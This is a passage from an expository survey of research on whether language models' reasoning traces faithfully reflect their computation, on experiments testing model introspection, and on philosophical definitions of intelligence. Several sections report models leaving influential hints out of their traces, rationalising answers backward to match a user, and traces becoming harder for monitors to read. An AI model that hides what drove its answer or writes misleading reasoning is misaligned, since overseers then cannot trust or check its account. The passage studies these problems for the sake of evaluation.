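| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Traces were unusually likely to leave out the professor's influence when Claude judged them, but the phrase search counted them as acknowledging it more often than any other hint. One likely reason is that Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention. A trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently reached would pass the phrase search, but Claude might reject it.

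DeepSeek-R1 also scored much higher here than in the earlier study, at 74.8% compared with 39%. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and updates to the model could explain the difference. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on the test, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

Young's test may also wrongly count some traces as unfaithful. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted option, since there are three other options. If its trace doesn't mention the hint, the test counts it as unfaithful, even though the hint had no effect. He set the models to avoid random choices, which should make this less common, but he ran each unhinted question only once. Running each one several times would show how often the answer changes without a hint.

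*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model reconsider an option, and the model then writes a good argument for it. If that argument leads to the answer, the trace is incomplete but not false. In the cosine problem, by contrast, the trace presents a value as the result of a calculation when the model worked backwards from the user's answer to get it. A test that only checks for the hint would count both traces as unfaithful, but an evaluator can learn something about the mechanism from the incomplete one.

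Whether an evaluator sees the trace also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that the models are suppressing the hint, but a short final answer would leave out most of a long trace anyway. Kambhampati and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the full traces of their leading models, and that OpenAI sometimes shows a summary instead. A summary is closer to an explanation given after the fact, and an evaluator can't assume that the model used it to reach the answer.

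### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Hint experiments test whether a trace leaves out a cause of the model's answer. Researchers can also change the trace to test whether it affects the answer. They might stop the model partway through its working and make it answer at once. If it gives the same answer, the missing steps probably weren't needed. Or they might insert a mistake, such as changing "7 + 8 = 15" to "7 + 8 = 14", and see whether it carries through to the answer.

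Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did both in 2023 and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. They also replaced the trace with a row of dots, which gave the model the same number of extra passes through its layers but no written working. The dots didn't improve accuracy. This suggests that the models were using the trace's content, and not just the extra computation.

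If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the trace, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have read it and corrected the mistake. If the answer does change, the altered step affected it, but this doesn't show why the model wrote the original step. The 9 in the example with the colleague would pass this test.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

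In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to make sense in order to help. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some training examples included a trace from A\*, a standard search algorithm.

A\* scores each cell in a maze by adding the steps taken to reach it and the rows and columns between it and the goal. A cell three steps from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, scores 9. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next, and its trace lists each cell it considers. Unlike a trace in English, an A\* trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether every step is valid for the maze.

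The researchers trained one network on mazes and solutions alone, and another on mazes, A\* traces and solutions. For a third, they swapped the traces around so that each maze came with its own solution but another maze's trace. Each network saw 500,000 examples. The middle three columns show how often each network found a correct path:

| Training examples | Familiar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves | Correct paths with a valid trace (familiar mazes) |
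|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Solutions with the right traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the one trained on the right traces, and better on caves. The difference on caves was larger in a second pair of networks, trained on a different kind of maze, where the one with swapped traces found a correct path 95.4% of the time and the one with the right traces 62.1%. When the researchers rewarded this second pair for correct paths, the accuracy of the network with the right traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on the kind of maze it had trained on. But the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

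These results show that a trace can improve a network's answers without describing how it found them, but they don't show what the swapped traces contributed. Each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another pass through its layers, and the network can use the activations from that pass later. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small networks to use rows of dots in this way, and the networks solved problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. The traces may also have taught the maze networks about the grid during training. Comparing the maze networks with the one trained only on solutions doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

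The network trained on the right traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also argue from this that the network had copied the style of the algorithm without learning how it works, but the evidence for this is weaker. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. In a separate test with longer problems, the figure was 51.8%. However, a trace of 4,250 tokens contains about 850 operations, and the checker rejects the whole trace if one is wrong. A network that made one mistake in every 1,300 operations would write a completely valid trace only about half the time, and it could still be using the correct operations to find the path.

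Most of the experiments also used small networks trained on a single task. The researchers report broadly similar results after further training Qwen3-8B, an existing language model. These results still don't establish that large models ignore the content of their own traces, because training on unrelated traces doesn't teach a model to rely on them.

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, recommend that users stop treating traces as explanations. They describe a study in which people were more likely to accept wrong answers they couldn't check when they also saw a trace or a summary of one. That is a good reason not to accept an answer just because its trace is convincing. An evaluator studying the mechanism can still use the trace to form a hypothesis and then test it.

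### Problems that need written working

Some problems take more steps than a model can do in a single pass through its layers. The model can't finish solving these before it starts writing, so at least some of the reasoning trace can't have been invented after the fact.

In another Anthropic experiment, the text the model wrote gave it information that it hadn't put together internally. The prompt hid a word in the first letters of four other words and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine those letters. The researchers found features for the separate letters but no sign that the network had represented the whole word before writing it. The model could start responding to the word's meaning only after it had written the word.

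Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish between traces that rationalise an answer and traces that carry out the computation needed to reach it. They repeated earlier hint experiments, but with hints that the models could use only by reasoning through several steps. The models' traces then showed that they were using the hints. In the original experiments, a model could copy the hinted letter without any working, so there was little need for the hint to appear in the trace.

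A trace is better evidence when the model can't solve the problem without it. An evaluator can check this by asking for an immediate answer. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needs the trace for something, and the evaluator can change individual steps to see which ones matter. If accuracy stays the same, the trace may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Even a model that needs its trace could write it in a form that people can't follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's traces had become less monitorable, meaning that problems were harder to detect by reading them.

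### A theorem about tests of faithfulness

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove a limit on tests that change a model's input or trace and measure only its responses. If a faithful mechanism and an unfaithful one respond identically to every change the tester can make, no test that uses only those responses can tell them apart.

Let R(A) and R(B) be the profiles of the two mechanisms, and let g be any rule that turns a profile into a verdict. If R(A) = R(B), then g(R(A)) = g(R(B)), so no rule can distinguish mechanisms that have the same profile. The same problem arises with two algorithms that give the same output for every input, except that here the tester can edit the trace as well as the question.

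The result depends on which interventions the tester can make. Suppose two systems both answer 85 to 47 + 38 and write the same working. The first uses its written steps to reach the answer. The second looks up the answer in a table, and its written steps play no part in the answer. If the tester can only reword the steps, both systems will still answer 85, so she can't distinguish them. If she can also change "carry the 1" to "carry the 0", the first will answer 75 and the second will still answer 85.

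Behavioural tests of faithfulness may still work in some cases, because the theorem doesn't show that any real model has an unfaithful mechanism that matches a faithful one under every change a tester could make. Mohammad and colleagues say that a richer set of interventions, or access to the network's internal states, could separate mechanisms that a narrower test can't.

Their experiments found a more basic problem with existing methods for detecting unfaithful traces, which is that the same method can give different verdicts on the same trace. They ran these methods on 14,996 traces, including pairs that differed only in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing. The verdicts often disagreed, but more than 80% of the disagreement came from random variation between runs rather than from the changes to the traces. Their own detector, which uses the network's internal states,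 was more consistent than a single run of any existing method. Combining four runs of an existing method made it nearly as consistent.

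## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, it was probably repeating how people describe addition. Other self-reports, meaning a model's statements about its own states or processes, may be more accurate. Researchers use "introspection" to mean an ability to report such states that goes beyond imitation. They disagree about what it requires, so a result can count as introspection under one definition but not another.

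### Rival definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the least demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description was most likely an imitation of human writers, with no relevant causal link to the model's states.

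They accept a second case, in which a model estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2, so high temperatures tend to produce more eccentric text. The model doesn't receive the setting as an input, but it does receive the text it has already written. If it writes a plain sentence and then correctly guesses that its temperature is low, the temperature has helped cause the report.

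Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this with a woman who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that someone used on her while she slept, and reports a fever. Her temperature caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning access to facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. They define introspection as a process that is more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation.

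Researchers tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then reported whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one. The researchers then had all four models judge the temperature from the sentences and prompts. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models were, and no more accurate than chance.

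A correct guess about temperature can therefore meet the first definition and fail the second. Even guesses that were always right would fail the second if another model could make the same guesses from the same text. Separately, the chance-level accuracy suggests that temperature had little influence on these reports, so even the causal link was weak.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also requires the model to represent internally that it is in a given state before it reports that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model's activations for love and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model may not have represented the fact that it was thinking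 about love until it wrote the word. Lindsey's other requirements are that the report be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own earlier output.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly requires privileged access for introspection, along with what it calls second-order computation, in which the report comes from a state that represents another of the model's states. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, but it would work like a smoke alarm, without representing the activations as activations. They acknowledge that they have no direct test to distinguish such a rule from second-order computation.

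An evaluator who wants to know how a system reached an answer can often drop this last requirement. If a programmer made the carrying program print "I carried the 1" whenever the carry digit was 1, the message would be reliable evidence of carrying. The requirement matters more for states that nobody has tested, because the reliability of one message gives no reason to trust the program's other messages.

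### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of another model trained on the same facts. They first trained Meta's Llama 70B to answer questions about what it would write. For example, a model might continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". If it is given the opening words and asked for the second character of its continuation, the right answer is "i". The model has to answer without writing out the continuation or any reasoning. Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

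Without training, models predicted their own answers about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. With 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of prompts that it hadn't trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama itself had received. Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match.

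Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, by working out what it would write and then reading off the second character. This would be privileged access, because GPT-4o can't run Llama's weights, but it would reveal only the model's answer. Either of the two adding programs could predict that its answer to 47 + 38 would be odd by finding 85 and checking the last digit, and the prediction wouldn't show how it adds. The self-predictions were also poor for long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks that involve self-knowledge.

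Llama may also have had an advantage because GPT-4o is a very different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by including very similar models, such as versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights. The study used the two measures of grammatical knowledge described earlier, which are the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences and its answer when asked which is better. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

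The researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. They focused on 294 sentence pairs, leaving out those that nearly every model responded to in the same way. The models did well whether measured by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, but the two measures often favoured different sentences. Agreement between them was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted an unrelated model's, but no better than they predicted a near-identical model's. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no sign that models have privileged access to their own internal states.

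This is good evidence that a model's answers about grammar are a poor measure of the knowledge it uses to write. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because the prompts asked about English rather than about the model. A model could have access to its own probabilities and still not use them to answer questions about English.

### Reporting learned preferences

Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models to take risks or write insecure code, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also quantify what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height.

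For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. Weights of −60 on ceiling height and 20 on floor area would make Macbeth prefer a small condo with low ceilings to a large one with high ceilings, other things being equal. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't infer them from what people usually want.

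The researchers estimated each model's learned weights from its new choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its learned weights. Copies of the models without the preference training gave reports that hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01).

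The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Singh and colleagues, who call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, report that the extra training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Whether these reports show privileged access depends on what the outside observer can see. An observer can estimate the weights by watching the model make many choices, as the researchers did, but not by reading only the question. The model may also have learned a fact from the choices, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", and recall it when asked without using the process that makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

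Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task to study how models with accurate and inaccurate reports differ internally. They trained Qwen3-32B on characters' choices and saved copies as it learned. An early copy's choices correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82), but its reports correlated weakly with its choices (0.25). In a later copy, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. So a model can learn a preference before it can report it accurately.

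They then used the two copies to build 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models made choices that closely followed the intended weights, but only the one built on the later copy reported those weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. The similarity between the patterns of contributions to the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

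This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices. But all the accurate reporters came from the later copy, so some of the difference could reflect how long the copies had trained. A separate experiment makes it more plausible that reports and choices share a stored preference. Qwen3-14B never learned to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences early in the network.

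### Injecting a concept into the activations

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed models' internal states directly and checked whether their reports changed. A trial with the concept "dust" has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on "Tell me about dust", records the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents dust.
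2. A new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on only some trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the researcher adds the numbers for dust to its activations at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. In control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
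4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply. A success must be coherent, say that there is an injected thought, identify it correctly, and report the detection before mentioning the word.

The last condition rules out replies in which the model notices that it has started writing about dust and infers the thought from that. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the Claude models that Anthropic had publicly released claimed to detect a thought.

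A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose the researcher injects a concept in half of the trials. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but even at that rate a "yes" would mean at least an 87% chance of an injection. If the model says "no" to 80% of injections, the chance of an injection after a "no" is still 44%. The real chance may be lower, because some of the failures were garbled or named the wrong concept. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

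To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Affirmative answers did not increase. The model's reports did depend on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey omitted it and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

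In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the activations for "bread" to the part of the conversation before the word, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. So the model's account of its intention depended partly on its earlier activations, and a researcher could make the account false by changing those activations.

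### What the reports may be responding to

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, researchers calculate a label from a model's activations and test whether the model can predict it. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), for example, ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They used a probe for moral wrongness to sort the resulting activations into two groups. After being shown some sentences with their group labels, the model labelled new ones considerably better than chance.

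However, a model could notice that one group of sentences describes bad behaviour and use that to label new sentences, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe then picked out an arbitrary pattern in the activations, which a model with access to them could in principle still report. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

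Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on the directions in which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the numbers the model assigns to each token before its first layer. These numbers contain no information about what the later layers compute. Given the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

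They found the same in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome. From the activations, that study measured the strength of the true answer and the false one, sorted each into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' classifier saw only the two names "France" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate a conflict. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

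| | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that saw two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The table shows that the input contains enough information to reach the models' scores, so those scores aren't evidence of privileged access. It doesn't show that the classifier learns faster, because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. The scores aren't evidence that models lack privileged access, either. The test with shuffled labels is also demanding, because a person who can report feeling anxious couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary set of her neurons.

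Concept injection avoids this problem because an outsider who sees only the prompt can't tell that anything has changed. But in Lindsey's experiment the model only had to distinguish altered trials from normal ones, so it could have been detecting that something was unusual rather than detecting injections in particular. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered the prompt instead of the activations, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi."

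The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, and Gemma 3 27B largely did. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama and Qwen also labelled altered prompts as injections. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice, none of the three models reliably distinguished it from injection. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened.

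The two-choice test is less revealing, because a model that noticed the altered prompt had no accurate answer to choose. The failure on the three-choice test is odd, because the added sentences were in the prompt and recognising them takes no introspection. The models may have misunderstood the question or favoured one answer, and either would be an auxiliary factor. Even so, these results mean that success on the two-choice test isn't enough to show that a model detects changes to its activations as such.

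The Claude models might do better. Lindsey injected a concept into them while they read an unrelated sentence, then asked them either to name the thought or to copy the sentence. All of them did both at rates well above chance, so they weren't simply mistaking the injected concept for text in the prompt. The three-choice test would show whether they can also tell an injection from a suggestive prompt.

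Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect a change, and ask what the detection consists of. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something has changed but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word. Some of Lindsey's data fit this. When Lindsey injected strong random patterns, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern. But its successes with real concepts required naming the right one out of 50, and always guessing the same word would be right only 2% of the time.

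### How an injection leads to a report

Other researchers have studied the networks' internals to find out what the reports depend on. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues describe features late in the network, which they call gates, that promote the default answer that there is no injected thought. An injection activates earlier features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. When they disabled the evidence carriers, the main gate became more active. Some of the features feeding into the carriers were specific to the injected concept, such as food features for bread, while others responded regardless of the concept. The second kind could let a model detect a thought that it can't name.

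Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where the injection was, a question that a general tendency to say yes can't answer. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label or "none", and only the first token of its reply counts, so it can't use its own writing as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages over six ways of labelling the tokens were:

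| Model | Injected trials: correct position | Normal trials: correct "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Each model's figures are for 100 concepts, taken from the 300 on which it had done best in preliminary tests. The wording also affected the results a great deal. Llama correctly answered "none" on 70% of normal trials when the labels were digits in order, but on 13% when the same digits were in random order.

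The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another. "Gate heads" affect whether the model reports an injection, and "router heads" help select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values during an injected run, the model tended to answer "none". When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the model most often gave that token's label.

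They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Putting the word for a concept in the list without injecting the concept rarely led the models to choose that position. Injecting random patterns of the same size as the concepts left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

Zou and colleagues count detecting anomalies as introspection, not as an alternative to it. They argue that it meets Lindsey's criteria as long as the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues' definition is stricter. Finding the heads doesn't settle whether they represent the model's states as states, since a smoke alarm with a light for each room would also report where the smoke was. For an evaluator, the more important result is that these reports depend on the altered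 activations in a way that researchers can trace and change.

### Which states a model can report

A model may use a state without being able to report it. Zou and colleagues note that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have studied which representations a model can put into words. The other experiments partly answer this question. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal, and Qwen3-32B could use its learned preferences before it could report them.

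Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tried to train small models to report much simpler states, such as the activation of a single neuron on a particular word. The reports soon correlated well with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with another number, the reports often didn't change, especially for neurons in later layers. The models were relying on something that usually accompanied the activation. For example, if a neuron is usually active on French words, a model could report high values whenever the text is French, without using the activation.

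The researchers then replaced the activation with random numbers during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. This fixed most of the problem and also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, a model that had learned to report some neurons couldn't report others, or neurons in other layers, without more training.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models could use information about their internal states to control those states. They told four open models to repeat a fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining that a probe calculated the score from the model's activations. In one version, the score rose when the probe read the activations as more positive in sentiment. The text never changed, so a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. After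 50 rounds, the effects were small and varied between models and tasks. In the sentiment test, the probe's readings rose by similar amounts when the scores were random, so the rise is not evidence of control.

### When a self-report deserves weight

An evaluator should treat a self-report as behaviour that needs explaining, and can begin by checking whether another model could have produced the same report. If another model, given the same prompt, also answers that Claude carries the 1 when adding, Claude's report may still be true, but the fact that it came from Claude gives almost no extra reason to believe it. The best comparison is with a closely similar model, because a very different one may do worse for reasons unrelated to introspection.

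The next step is to change the state and see whether the report changes too. This doesn't always require white-box access. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, but Plunkett and colleagues gave the model new preferences through the company's fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the model on a customer's examples. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model can still check its reports about preferences by estimating those preferences from its choices, but she can't check reports about the steps of a calculation as directly.

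With white-box access, she can test natural and altered states separately, as Tang and colleagues recommend. The two tests can give different results:

| Accurate on natural states | Accurate on altered states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The report uses a cue that usually accompanies the state |
| No | Yes | The report detects interference but doesn't read the normal state |
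| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the state |

The first row can look like success to an evaluator who never intervenes on the model, and the second row can look like success to an evaluator who only injects concepts. Most of the evidence from concept injection concerns altered states, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can report its ordinary states. An evaluator can also check whether the report and the behaviour it describes rely on the same parts of the network, as Atkinson and colleagues did for preferences.

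A self-report deserves weight when the evaluator has measured its accuracy on similar, known states, when outsiders can't identify the state as accurately, and when the report changes with the state. The evaluator should use separate error rates for different answers, because a model like Opus 4.1 can be nearly always right when it reports a thought and often wrong when it denies one. She should also measure those rates with the wording she plans to use, since reordering the labels made Llama's false alarms far more common. Accuracy on one kind of report doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, so a model that correctly reports how much weight it gives ceiling height may still give a false account of how it adds 36 and 59.

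## Whether intelligence and reasoning should be defined by mechanism

Two researchers could agree on every step a model takes when it adds and every sum it gets right, yet disagree about whether it reasons or is intelligent, because they define those words differently. Under a behavioural definition, a system is intelligent if it acts well enough across a wide enough range of situations. A processing definition also requires that it produce this behaviour in the right kind of way.

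An evaluator who defines intelligence or reasoning by behaviour needs evidence about mechanism only to predict what the system will do in untested cases. An evaluator who defines them by processing could have a complete record of the system's behaviour and still not know whether it is intelligent or reasons, because mechanism is part of the definition.

### Behavioural definitions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. He proposed asking instead whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Some people objected that a machine might pass without having any thoughts. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks.

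In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) reads Turing as treating his test as a sufficient condition for thinking, so that any machine that passes does think, whatever is going on inside it. Turing didn't make passing a necessary condition, because he accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 study thought GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought so of the real people. But a judge who makes small talk learns little about whether a system can prove a theorem. Later behavioural definitions therefore require success at many kinds of task.

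The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most precise of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent, π, that receives observations and rewards from an environment, μ, and chooses actions. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that goes up to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Doing well in many environments raises the score, but simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

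The formula treats an agent purely as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. An imaginary table with an entry for every history would therefore get the same score as a system that worked out the same actions. The formula also doesn't account for the time or memory the agent uses. It can't be used directly as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions.

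In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more practical definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on capabilities rather than processes. They rank a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" system performs at or above the 90th percentile. The definition doesn't require humanlike thought, understanding or consciousness, partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure these.

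François Chollet's 2019 definition falls between the two categories. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. Two systems with identical chess results would differ in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as many games to learn. To apply this definition, an evaluator needs to know about the system's training as well as its outputs, but she doesn't need to know its algorithm.

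### Block and Searle

Block designed his conversational lookup table as a counterexample to behavioural definitions of intelligence. The machine's conversation is as sensible as a person's, but he held that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose its replies. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He didn't require the processing to resemble ours, so a Martian with a very different mind could still be intelligent.

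A common reply is that nobody could build the lookup table. Gilestro makes this reply in *The Mimicry Trap*, arguing that any real machine able to pass a demanding Turing test must be doing something more interesting than lookup. This gives evaluators good reason not to worry about giant tables, but it doesn't make the behavioural definition correct. A supporter could add a limit on the machine's size, but that would concede Block's point that intelligence depends on more than behaviour.

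The philosopher John Searle made a stronger claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rulebook to look up the characters by shape and passes back Chinese characters that make good answers. He does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, whatever the program is, can't by itself produce understanding.

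The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the objection reply that he might then be running a second mind whose thoughts he can't access. Gilestro adds that people understand language even though no single neuron does, so a whole can understand something that its parts don't. This shows that Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the whole system understands it, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

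Others suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols. He also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that it would reproduce the pattern of firing without the brain's power to produce understanding.

Finding out which algorithm a model uses could change Block's judgement of it but not Searle's. Block would want to know whether the model works out its replies or retrieves them. Searle's argument applies to any program, however sophisticated, so if he is right, no discovery about a model's algorithm could show that the algorithm alone gives it understanding.

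### Dennett on patterns

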